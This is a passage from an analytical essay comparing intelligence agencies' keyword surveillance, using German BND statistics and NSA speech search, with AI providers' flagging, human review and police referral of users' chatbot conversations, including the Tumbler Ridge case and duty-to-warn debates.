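The second row uses a stricter threshold, with an assumed recall of 50% and an assumed false-positive rate of 0.002%. A company with one check and 25 reviewers would have to choose a similar threshold, and would miss 400 dangerous conversations that its software could have found at a lower one. If traffic doubled and the company hired no more reviewers, it would have to raise the threshold again, and recall would fall even though the software hadn't changed.

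### Thirty-seven million matches in Germany

The best official record for testing this arithmetic comes from Germany, where the BND may search for approved terms in international communications that begin or end in the country. A parliamentary panel, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, reports on these searches every year. Its *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2012) contains the most extreme figures, which are for 2010.

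| Subject | Search terms (first half / second half of 2010) | Communications that matched | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| International terrorism | 1,944 / 1,808 | 10,213,329 | 29 |
| Arms trade and weapons proliferation | 12,843 / 13,304 | 27,079,533 | 180 |
| People smuggling | 313 / 321 | 45,655 | 4 |
| Total | 15,100 / 15,433 | 37,338,517 | 213 |

One match in about 175,000 was relevant, a precision of roughly 0.0006%. A communication counted as relevant if it had intelligence value, which is a much lower bar than revealing a plot.

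The 37 million in the panel's report are only the communications that matched a search term, so they correspond to the flags in the worked example. The panel doesn't give the total that the BND searched. DW's *Data monitoring* (2013) described the 37 million as messages and other data that the BND had "gathered", which could suggest that they were everything the agency looked through. People at the BND can't have read all the matches, since there were more than 100,000 a day.

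Without the total, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate. Precision was about 1,500 times worse than in the example with a single check, but the published figures don't separate the effect of looser search terms from that of rarer targets.

### How much was spam, and how much was speech

Nearly all the terrorism matches (10,208,525) were emails, but none of the 29 relevant items was. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium blamed spam, which by general estimates made up about 90% of international email at the time. Some search terms were common words or words then in the news, and both appear often in spam.

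The panel doesn't say how many of the matches were spam. If 90% of them were also spam, about 3.7 million genuine communications remained, and one in 17,500 of those was relevant. Even if 99% were spam, only about one in 1,750 of the rest was relevant. Spam therefore explains much of the total, but precision would have been very low even without it.

The same searches returned a far higher share of relevant matches outside email. Other sources produced 4,804 of the terrorism matches, including all 29 relevant ones, so about one in 166 was relevant. For people smuggling, four of the 56 matches from outside email were relevant, and all four were voice calls.

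Few of the matches were voice calls, but calls made up 83 of the 213 relevant communications: five about terrorism, 74 about arms and four about smuggling. The panel doesn't say how many of the 2010 matches were calls, but the Bundestag's published report shows that 58 of the 1,804 terrorism matches in 2012 were.

Those calls don't show that keyword spotting worked, because the BND probably found most of them by the number dialled, which takes no speech recognition. Its search terms included "formal" ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and "content" ones, such as the names of military goods. In 2012 more than nine in ten of the terrorism terms and all of the smuggling terms were formal. The reports don't say whether the BND searched the speech itself.

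### Fewer matches, as many useful results

Compared with other years, 2010 looks like an outlier, though an instructive one. The 2008 and 2009 figures below come from the Bundestag's report for 2009, and the 2011 and 2012 figures come from its report for 2012.

| Year | Matches | Relevant | Matches per relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,211,790 | 394 | 5,600 |
| 2009 | 6,841,725 | 278 | 24,600 |
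| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 213 | 175,000 |
| 2011 | 2,875,000 | 290 | 9,900 |
| 2012 | 851,691 | 288 | 3,000 |

Between 2008 and 2010, the number of matches rose 17-fold while the number of relevant items fell by almost half. Over the next two years, matches fell by 98% while the number of relevant items rose.

The clearest example is terrorism, where matches fell from 329,628 in 2011 to 1,804 in 2012, yet the number of relevant items barely changed, from 136 to 137. Precision rose from 0.04% to 7.6% because the BND had eliminated more than 99% of the false matches. The Bundestag report credits improvements to the automatic selection process after a worldwide wave of spam in 2010. The end of that wave must have helped too, since the panel had noted that spam was already declining in the second half of 2010.

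In 2012, the BND's searches on the arms trade still produced 849,497 matches but only 107 relevant items. The BND used 1,432 content terms for that subject and fewer than 90 for terrorism. It used none for smuggling, where about one match in nine was relevant. This fits the idea that words produce more false alarms than phone numbers do, but it's weak evidence because the subjects differ in other ways.

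The 2010 spam wave is a warning to AI providers that the false-positive rate depends on the traffic as well as on the software. A classifier tested in spring could raise false alarms much more often in autumn if a bombing is in the news or a popular game has millions of people asking how to defuse a bomb.

### The latest German figures

By 2021 the system had become very small. The BND captured 691 communications that year and wrote 59 intelligence reports from its searches, according to the Bundestag's report. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2024) gives 543 communications and 22 reports for 2022. That is about one report for every 12 communications in 2021 and one for every 25 in 2022.

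These ratios are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because they count written reports rather than relevant communications, and a single report might draw on several communications. The number of search terms had also fallen, from more than 15,000 at a time in 2010 to 1,286 in the second half of 2022. Still, the drop from 175,000 matches per useful item to a couple of dozen is far too large to come from the new definition.

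The panel has since also reported on 2023, but the public can no longer check how many of the captured communications were useful. Members of the Left party asked how many were relevant in 2022 and 2023. In *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026), the federal government refused to answer, arguing that such details could reveal the agencies' methods and lead the people they watch to communicate differently. The parliamentary panel still receives the figures in secret.

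### What the German reports can't measure

The reports contain no estimate of recall, so the 137 relevant terrorism items of 2012 might have been nearly everything there was to find or a small fraction of it. The steady number of finds also doesn't prove that the BND lost no relevant items when it tightened its selection, because the items it found in 2012 were different from the ones it found in 2011.

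The law also limits how much the BND may search. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024) quotes the rule that the agency may intercept at most 20% of the capacity of the transmission routes named in an interception order. Because the limit applies to capacity, the BND could intercept a larger share of the actual traffic on a half-empty cable. It can't check messages outside the intercepted part against its search terms.

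A separate power lets the BND search for communications about a particular person in danger abroad, usually a kidnapping victim. In 2009 it used this power in four cases, all involving pirate attacks, and the Bundestag report lists 436 relevant reports containing personal data. The general searches on terrorism and arms produced 278 relevant items from 6.8 million matches in the same year. The panel doesn't say how many communications matched in the piracy cases, so the precision of those searches is unknown. But the BND already knew that a crime was under way and roughly whose communications might concern it, which raises the base rate of relevant communications among those searched.

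Such narrow searches don't always succeed. In 2021 the BND used eight terms to look for a German abducted abroad, but the search produced no reports. In 2022 it used 43 terms in five abduction cases and wrote two reports, according to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium.

### School accounts

American schools use a company called Gaggle to monitor what pupils write in their school accounts. Its software scans for signs of violence, self-harm and other trouble, and Gaggle's staff check flagged material before alerting the school.

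*Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (Sharon Lurye, Associated Press, 2025) reports figures obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

A precision of a little over a third is thousands of times better than the BND's in 2010, partly because people had already screened the school alerts. The base rate must also matter a lot, since unhappy teenagers are much more common in a school than arms dealers are in Germany's international traffic. A teacher who knows the pupil can often settle a case with a short talk, which a BND analyst can't have with the sender of a suspicious fax.

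The alerts also cover what pupils write to AI models. In autumn 2025 a 13-year-old in Florida used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle flagged the question and the police arrested him. According to the Volusia County Sheriff's Office, he told officers that he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. Threat classifiers and checks for alarming words are both designed to flag a question like this, but the software couldn't determine whether the boy was serious.

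### Prison calls

Keyword search in recorded speech also has a civilian use in American jails. *Scary and chilling* (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021) describes Verus, a LEO Technologies system that transcribes calls with Amazon's speech-to-text software and searches them for keywords. The jail in Suffolk County, New York, scanned as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month. The sheriff had requested the funding to fight gangs and violent crime, but the jail listened for a much wider range of subjects.

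That volume is 10,000 hours a month. If the jail had a list of 50 terms, and each produced one false hit per ten hours of speech, it would get 50,000 false hits a month. Checking them at half a minute each would take staff about 420 hours, which is less than three people's full-time work.

A jail has far fewer conversations to monitor than a large AI provider, and a larger share of them are probably dangerous, since many of the people on the calls are suspected or convicted of crimes. It can therefore tolerate a false-alarm rate that would overwhelm the provider. But false hits expose the prisoners' relatives and friends on those calls just as much as the prisoners.

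### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Signs of a mental health crisis are much more common in ChatGPT conversations than the one in 100,000 assumed in the worked example. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

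If those shares still hold and a billion people use ChatGPT in a week, about 1.5 million of them show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. The table applies the formula with the same 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate as before.

| What the provider looks for | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous conversations in the worked example | 0.001% | 0.9% |
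| Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 8% |
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 31% |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 57% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. It appears very poor at finding plotters and quite good at finding people who may be suicidal only because plotters are rarer.

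The rows for users overstate precision if the software checks each message separately. At 3 billion messages a day, a billion users write about 21 messages each per week. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, a harmless user has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag in a week, if the errors are independent. The software would then wrongly flag about 20 million users a week, and precision for suicidal users would drop from 57% to about 6%. Recall would rise somewhat, since the software would have several chances to notice a person in crisis.

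False positives can also distort the base rate itself. If a company estimates prevalence by counting its classifier's flags, the measured share *m* is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the measured share is 0.15%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%, the true share would be 0.11%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would be about 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, and it warned that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly when the conversations are so rare. Its estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

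Even with a precision of 57%, people could not review all these cases. Every week, the software would flag about 1.35 million users correctly and a million wrongly. If each reviewer handled 100 cases a day, five days a week, reviewing them all would take about 4,700 reviewers. Most of these users therefore have to be helped by the model's own reply rather than by a human reviewer.

### How much error an action can tolerate

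A mild response can rest on a weaker suspicion than a harsh one, and a short formula shows how much weaker. Let *B* be the good done by acting on a real case and *C* the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

precision > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the provider responds to a flagged conversation with a gentler reply that mentions a helpline. If helping one person in danger is worth irritating 500 others, the provider should do this whenever precision is above 0.2%. The single check in the worked example has a precision of 0.9%, so it is good enough here.

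If a wrongful police visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, precision must be above 50% for the visits to do more good than harm. The two independent checks reach 45%, just short of that, and if they share mistakes, precision is far below 50%. If a wrongful visit does three times as much harm as a justified one does good, precision must be above 75%.

Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, and people will disagree about them. NIST had to make a similar guess for its keyword search test. Its limit of ten false hits for each real one implies a precision of at least about 9%. The BND's terrorism searches nearly reached that level in 2012. In 2010, the BND's searches as a whole would have been worthwhile only if one relevant item justified the trouble of about 175,000 irrelevant ones.

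The schools show what can happen when an institution responds severely to a weak signal. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose offensive joke in an online chat set off her school's monitoring software. She was arrested the same morning and spent the night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". A talk with a teacher would have done her little harm, even though the flag was wrong about her intentions.

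A provider can use the same score for several actions by setting a different threshold for each. At a low score, the model might only change its tone, while at a higher one the provider might show a helpline number or send the conversation to a reviewer. Mild responses also have drawbacks when a system gives them to millions of people. Someone who gets a helpline number every time they mention a bad day may stop telling the model anything, and a teenager may do the same after one mistaken alert to a parent.

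## Human review and referral to the police

In both systems, software can flag a call or a chat, and a person then decides whether it matters. The NSA's linguists often knew a good deal about the people they listened to, whereas an AI company's reviewer is normally reading a stranger's words and may have to decide quickly whether to send the police to that person's home.

### From a hit to a report at the NSA

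When a search found a term in a call, the call moved up a linguist's queue. The linguist listened to enough of it to judge whether it was worth more time, then translated or transcribed the useful parts. If the call helped answer a question from another part of the government, the NSA sent a report. The agency had no police officers to send, so any action was up to whoever received the report, such as the FBI or a military commander.

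Most mistakes at the listening stage did little harm. A linguist who opened a call because of the word "operation" and heard two people discussing hernia surgery could close it, and the callers never found out. A wrong report could do far more damage, especially in a war zone, but at least one person who understood the language had to listen to the call first.

It could take days for a linguist to open an intercepted call. Once somebody had understood it, the agency could report it very quickly, and it aimed to get its most urgent reports, known as CRITICs, to the president within ten minutes.

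### The messages of 10 September 2001

On the day before the 11 September attacks, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic. According to translations leaked to the American press in June 2002, one speaker said "The match is about to begin" and another said "Tomorrow is zero hour". Linguists reportedly translated the messages on 12 September.

The joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees, which finished in December 2002, supports the outline of this story in more cautious terms. It found that between 8 and 10 September the NSA intercepted some communications that suggested possible terrorist activity, but did not translate or distribute them until after the attacks. It also found that the intelligence agencies had backlogs of untranslated material, and put their readiness in the languages most important for counterterrorism at only 30%.

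The messages probably could not have stopped the attacks, although people often retell the episode as if they could. They named a day but no target or method. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, told the inquiry that the agency had no intercepts suggesting that al-Qaeda was planning an attack on American soil. According to later accounts, the speakers may have meant a military offensive in Afghanistan. A linguist who had translated both messages within the hour could have reported only that something might happen the next day. But whatever the speakers meant, a message about "tomorrow" cannot serve as a warning if nobody reads it for two days.

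Even a small shortage of staff can produce such a delay. If 1,100 flagged calls arrive each day and the linguists can review 1,000, then after a month 3,000 calls are waiting and a new one waits three days. Ranking solves this for the calls that score highly, but the rest wait even longer. "The match is about to begin" contains no word that would be on a list of terrorist vocabulary, so the call would have reached the top only for some other reason, such as the phone number.

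### How OpenAI handles a flag

Under OpenAI's policy of April 2026, when an automated system flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for more detailed review. Reviewers have limited access to information about users and must keep it confidential.

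If the user's conduct warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the same person's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement involves no one outside the company.

A limited number of cases show signs of potentially serious real-world harm and get a deeper investigation. Staff assess the risk using structured criteria, which the policy doesn't list, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

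A reviewer has to decide mostly from text whether both of those adjectives apply. Whether a threat is credible depends partly on whether the user owns a gun, has attacked anyone before or lives near the intended victim. The police can look up much of this, while the provider usually can't. But the provider is the one that has the conversation, so neither can assess the risk well alone.

Banning someone also has a drawback that an eavesdropper doesn't face. The NSA had no reason to make a target stop using the phone, because it would then have had nothing to listen to. When a provider closes an account, it stops helping a possibly dangerous user but can no longer monitor them. The user can open an account under another name or switch to a chatbot from another company, whose staff don't know about the earlier chats.

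### The people who read the chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that "a small team" reviews threats and has the authority to ban users. The Pulitzer Center's investigation concluded that this team reads the darkest chats too late to help. A former worker, whom the investigation calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

Whether a small team is enough depends on how many messages the software flags. At 3 billion messages a day, flagging one in 100,000 would produce 30,000 flags a day. If a reviewer can handle 100 a day, as in the earlier example, that would require 300 reviewers on duty each day, not counting deeper investigations.

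The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators, who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. They were looking at images and videos as well as text, so the comparison is imperfect, but reading suicidal and violent conversations all day is probably harmful too.

Reviewers may also get worse at noticing real threats when most of what they see is harmless. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on chat reviewers. But if the effect carries over, reviewers miss a larger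 share of real threats at work than they would in a test where half the conversations contained one.

The company can also learn of a harmful conversation from a user's report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's European reporting form with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered only one of the group's reports of harmful content. Someone at OpenAI may have read the others without replying, but a user who gets no answer has little reason to send another report.

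People read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models as well as for safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to show this use of prompts for improving models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In August 2025, OpenAI's rule was that it might go to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It had already applied a similar test to a Canadian user and decided not to report them.

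On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that its systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for the "furtherance of violent activities". The company had banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided not to because it saw no credible or imminent planning. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some had wanted to alert the police.

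The software and the first reviewers therefore worked as intended. The failure, if it was one, came at the last step, when people who had read the conversations decided whether they met the threshold for a referral. More reviewers or a better classifier would probably not have changed the outcome.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI said it saw no credible planning, but it was referring to the account it had closed eight months earlier. The company later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, so the two versions don't necessarily contradict each other. The second account also shows that a ban does little to stop someone who wants to come back.

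It is hard to say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. They knew about a troubled teenager in a house that had contained guns, while OpenAI knew that someone was writing about gun violence. Either might have acted on the combined information. This argument seems more persuasive than the view that the police already knew about the danger and another report would have changed nothing, though eight months is a long time for the effect of any police intervention to last.

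Canadian privacy law already allowed, but did not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life. After the shooting, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa to explain their decision. OpenAI then told the government that it would have reported the account under its newer, more flexible criteria.

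### How the rule changed

OpenAI's policy of April 2026 includes those more flexible criteria. A user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, because a person can be about to commit violence without discussing all three with a chatbot.

Research on school shootings supports the change. In the early 2000s, the US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 attacks on American schools. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack, but fewer than a fifth of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. A rule that requires an explicit plan would miss many such people. A looser rule will cover more of them, but also more people who talk in the same way and never hurt anyone. The study can't show how many of those there are, because it looked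 only at attackers.

The treatment of self-harm took a different course:

| Date | Threats to other people | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm | OpenAI refers no cases to the police, to protect users' privacy |
| September 2025 | Same rule | For under-18s, OpenAI says it will try to reach the parents, and the authorities if it can't and harm is imminent |
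| April 2026 | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk, under the more flexible criteria | OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents, and plans to let adults name a trusted contact |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT will be able to end chats fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account | Not part of the announcement |

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also reported the policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police. Two weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an exception for teenagers. The policy of April 2026 doesn't repeat that promise for adults, but it mentions referral only for harm to others. For adults in danger of suicide, it relies on crisis lines, professional help and people they trust.

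The number of cases alone would make routine referral impractical. By the estimate given earlier, about 1.5 million people a week might show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI reported one in 100 of them, it would be asking the police to make 15,000 visits a week. Alerts to parents avoid involving the police, but Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that these alerts did not always arrive.

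The automatic measures announced in October reduce the need for human review in a different way, because they don't require a reviewer to reach the case first. Constantin (2026) explains in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that several such endings may lead OpenAI to pause the account. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their child's have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. They don't yet get one for a pause, which presumably comes earlier and is a more useful time for a parent to step in.

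### What a count of referrals leaves out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little over two a day. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company did not break the referrals down by place or outcome, give a figure for an earlier quarter, or say how many accounts it had banned or paused.

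The number of flagged cases would show how selective the reviewers are. If they investigated 300 cases in depth and referred 200, they reported most of the serious cases they saw. If they investigated 30,000 and referred the same number, they decided against referring 149 out of every 150, and an outsider would want to know how many of those decisions were wrong.

Outcomes would help to show whether the referrals were justified, but they are hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. An arrest doesn't prove that the person intended an attack either, since making a threat can itself be a crime.

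OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One of them, according to Rijo, concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The second report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

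The farmer's lawyer denies that the man is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the objection is serious, because a violent message may be an answer to a question from the model or part of a story that the two were writing together, and investigators can't tell which without the replies. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read the exchange in context, so the police should be able to do the same.

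OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the 200 police referrals. The difference is partly because American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but can choose whether to report a threat of violence. An illegal image is also much easier to recognise than a sincere threat.

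OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, and Rijo points out that OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share. The most useful addition would be a retrospective count of violent attackers who had used ChatGPT. Whenever the police identify one, OpenAI could check whether its software had flagged the person, whether anyone had read the flag and what they had decided. Referral counts can't measure recall, but a few dozen of these cases would give the first rough estimate of it.

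### The Florida arrest

In one case from autumn 2026, Anthropic reported a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, to the local police. Wilkins, citing the local broadcaster WINK News, writes that she allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible. The police arrested her after the company's report, and she now faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony.

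According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a diary, and she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote. Their access matters to the criminal charge as well as to her privacy, because Florida's law covers threats that someone sends in a way that lets another person view them. A threat in a paper diary would not normally qualify. If a message to a chatbot does, that may be only because the provider's staff can read it. The monitoring that uncovered the alleged crime would then also be part of what made the message criminal.

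Supporters of referral can fairly reply that the alleged target was specific and close by, and that people would have blamed Anthropic for keeping quiet if she had carried out the plan. A conviction wouldn't establish whether she would have harmed anyone, because the offence is making the threat.

### Arguments for a duty to warn

American law lets a provider give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Some people think the law should require providers to do so, usually on the model of a duty that many American states place on therapists.

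That duty goes back to the 1969 murder of Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in Berkeley, California. Her killer had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did so briefly, found him rational and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

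The reasoning carries over to AI companies quite well in one respect, because a provider may be the only party that knows about a threat, and making a phone call is a small burden compared with the loss of a life. The provider also has an exact record of what the user wrote, whereas a therapist relies on notes and memory. A legal duty would apply to every provider, so companies with strict rules wouldn't lose their more secretive customers to companies with none. Staff who want to report a case, as some at OpenAI reportedly did in June 2025, could also cite the duty instead of relying on their own unease.

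In other respects a provider is a poor substitute for a therapist. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess risk and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, whereas OpenAI has about a billion users and has met none of them. The Tarasoff case is also an awkward argument for police referral, because the psychologist did tell the police but failed to warn the victim. A provider often cannot find out who the victim is.

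Some evidence suggests that the duty to warn backfires even for therapists. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. He attributed this to patients no longer confiding violent thoughts, or to therapists avoiding patients who have them. This is a single estimate that could easily reflect other differences between the states, and talking to a chatbot is not therapy. But the mechanism is plausible for AI users too, since they can switch to a model that runs on their own computer and reports to nobody.

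If the US government required companies to search their customers' messages for threats, courts might also treat the companies as government agents and apply the constitutional limits on searches. Congress avoided this problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. The same rule for threats of violence would give companies a reason not to monitor at all.

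### Arguments against calling the police

The harm from a mistaken referral depends heavily on what the police do when they arrive. They may only have a polite conversation at the door, but they arrive expecting a dangerous person, and the person they meet may be frightened, confused or armed. In The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, about one in five of those killed showed signs of mental illness. Most visits end without violence, and the figure doesn't measure the risk of visits prompted by chatbots. Still, users who alarm a reviewer are more likely than most to be in a mental health crisis.

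In November 2018 Facebook said that its suicide detection software had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. It published no systematic figures on the outcomes, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of these visits had saved a life and how many had made matters worse. OpenAI's 200 referrals raise the same difficulty.

The risks of referral also vary by country. A company with users almost everywhere will find some threats in places where the police torture suspects, or where the authorities might describe a planned protest as planned violence. In the Brazilian case, the FBI and a ministry handled the information before the local police did, which gave two more bodies a chance to stop a bad referral but also took time. A law requiring providers to report every credible threat to the local authorities would remove the company's discretion in the countries where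 it is most needed.

Legal pressure may push companies to report too much even without a formal duty to report. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. Several states also issued a subpoena in an inquiry into users' safety, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. Company lawyers will tend to favour reporting, because failing to report a killer is likely to bring lawsuits and front-page coverage, while reporting a harmless person usually has no consequences for the company.

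Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that American police were struggling to pick out the urgent cases from the huge number of child abuse reports that companies sent, many of which contained too little information to act on. If AI providers began reporting thousands of doubtful threats a week, the police would face the same kind of backlog as the NSA's linguists in 2001, and a real warning could again wait two days for someone to read it.

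A narrow duty to report is easier to defend than a broad one. It might apply only when a trained person has read the conversation and believes that someone is in imminent danger, and it could protect a company that reasonably decided not to report. Such a duty would probably have changed little in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff concluded that the danger wasn't imminent. To cover that case, the law would have to include serious threats with no date, which are much more common and much harder to judge. For those threats, calling a local threat assessment team, in which police officers work with psychologists and schools, may be a better first step than sending a patrol car. Many places have no such team, and a reviewer at an AI company may not know which places do.

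## What monitoring has found and what it has missed

The Tumbler Ridge chats and the messages of 10 September 2001 became publicly known because people died after these warning signs. Most missed conversations never come to light because nobody learns there was anything to find. Successes are better documented, but nearly all the accounts come from the organisation that did the monitoring, which chose which successes to report.

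### Searches that worked for the NSA

The Persian-language search for "negotiations" or "America" that Picone described is one of the earliest recorded successes, and it found political intelligence. People discussing a coalition in private have no particular reason to avoid the word "negotiations", so the case is weak evidence that the tool could find people who were being careful.

Most of the other cases come from Latin America. The Intercept quotes a 2011 memo that called Spanish the NSA's most mature language for speech-to-text. The Special Collection Service, a joint NSA and CIA unit that works out of embassies, had been testing the software in Mexico City since May 2010. The site's chief compared it to a team of extra scanners, according to *SIGINTers Use Human Language Technology to Great Advantage* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article. The software let analysts sift through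 hundreds of hours of calls, and they isolated a conversation about a threat to an American official.

This is probably the most impressive published case, because the conversation was both dangerous and urgent. One linguist working full time would need more than seven weeks to listen to 300 hours of calls, and by then the warning could be useless.

The 2011 memo adds two smaller examples. At the NSA's Texas site, an analyst who had just learned the system ran a keyword search and found unreported information about a target involved in drug trafficking. At a Latin American site, an official found intelligence about a Cuban official "in a fraction of the usual time".

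The technical director in Texas, writing the same year, credited the technology with finding tunnels in Tijuana, identifying bomb threats in Mexico City and providing information about the shooting of US customs officials in Potosí. This was almost certainly the February 2011 attack, three months before the article, in which gunmen killed the American agent Jaime Zapata on a Mexican highway. Keyword search hadn't prevented the attack, but it may have helped the agency work out who was responsible.

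The largest claim concerns Iraq, where the NSA began using the Real Time Regional Gateway in 2005 and added searchable voice traffic in 2006. The Intercept repeats a claim that the system helped break up insurgent networks and significantly reduce monthly deaths from improvised bombs.

### How much these successes prove

Like Picone, other authors had a stake in the tools. Some Texas analysts had taken part in the original testing, and the technical director there belonged to a team that promoted the technology to military leaders in Afghanistan. GCHQ's speech experts, who measured their own tools in 2009, were much less enthusiastic.

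None of the accounts gives the number of searches that found nothing. If an analyst ran 200 searches in a month and only one found an important call, the newsletter story about that call could be the same as if half the searches had worked. The cases therefore show that keyword search sometimes finds valuable calls, but not how often it does or how many it misses.

They also rarely separate word search from the agency's other tools. According to the NSA's Texas article, Spanish-language analysts had combined keyword search with software that recognised the speaker, the speaker's gender and the language. If speaker recognition cuts 10,000 calls to 40, and a search for "tunnel" then finds the right one, speaker recognition has ruled out 9,960 calls and the word search has saved someone from listening to at most 39 more. The Intercept's *328 NSA Documents Reveal “Vast Network” of Iranian Agents*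 (2018) describes enthusiasm for voice matching within the agency.

It is harder to tell how much speech recognition helped in Iraq, because the regional system combined several kinds of electronic surveillance, according to The Intercept's *Mission Creep* (2019). Phone locations and records of who called whom may have mattered more than anything callers said. The United States also sent about 30,000 extra troops in 2007, and many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda around the same time, so deaths from bombs would probably have fallen even without speech recognition.

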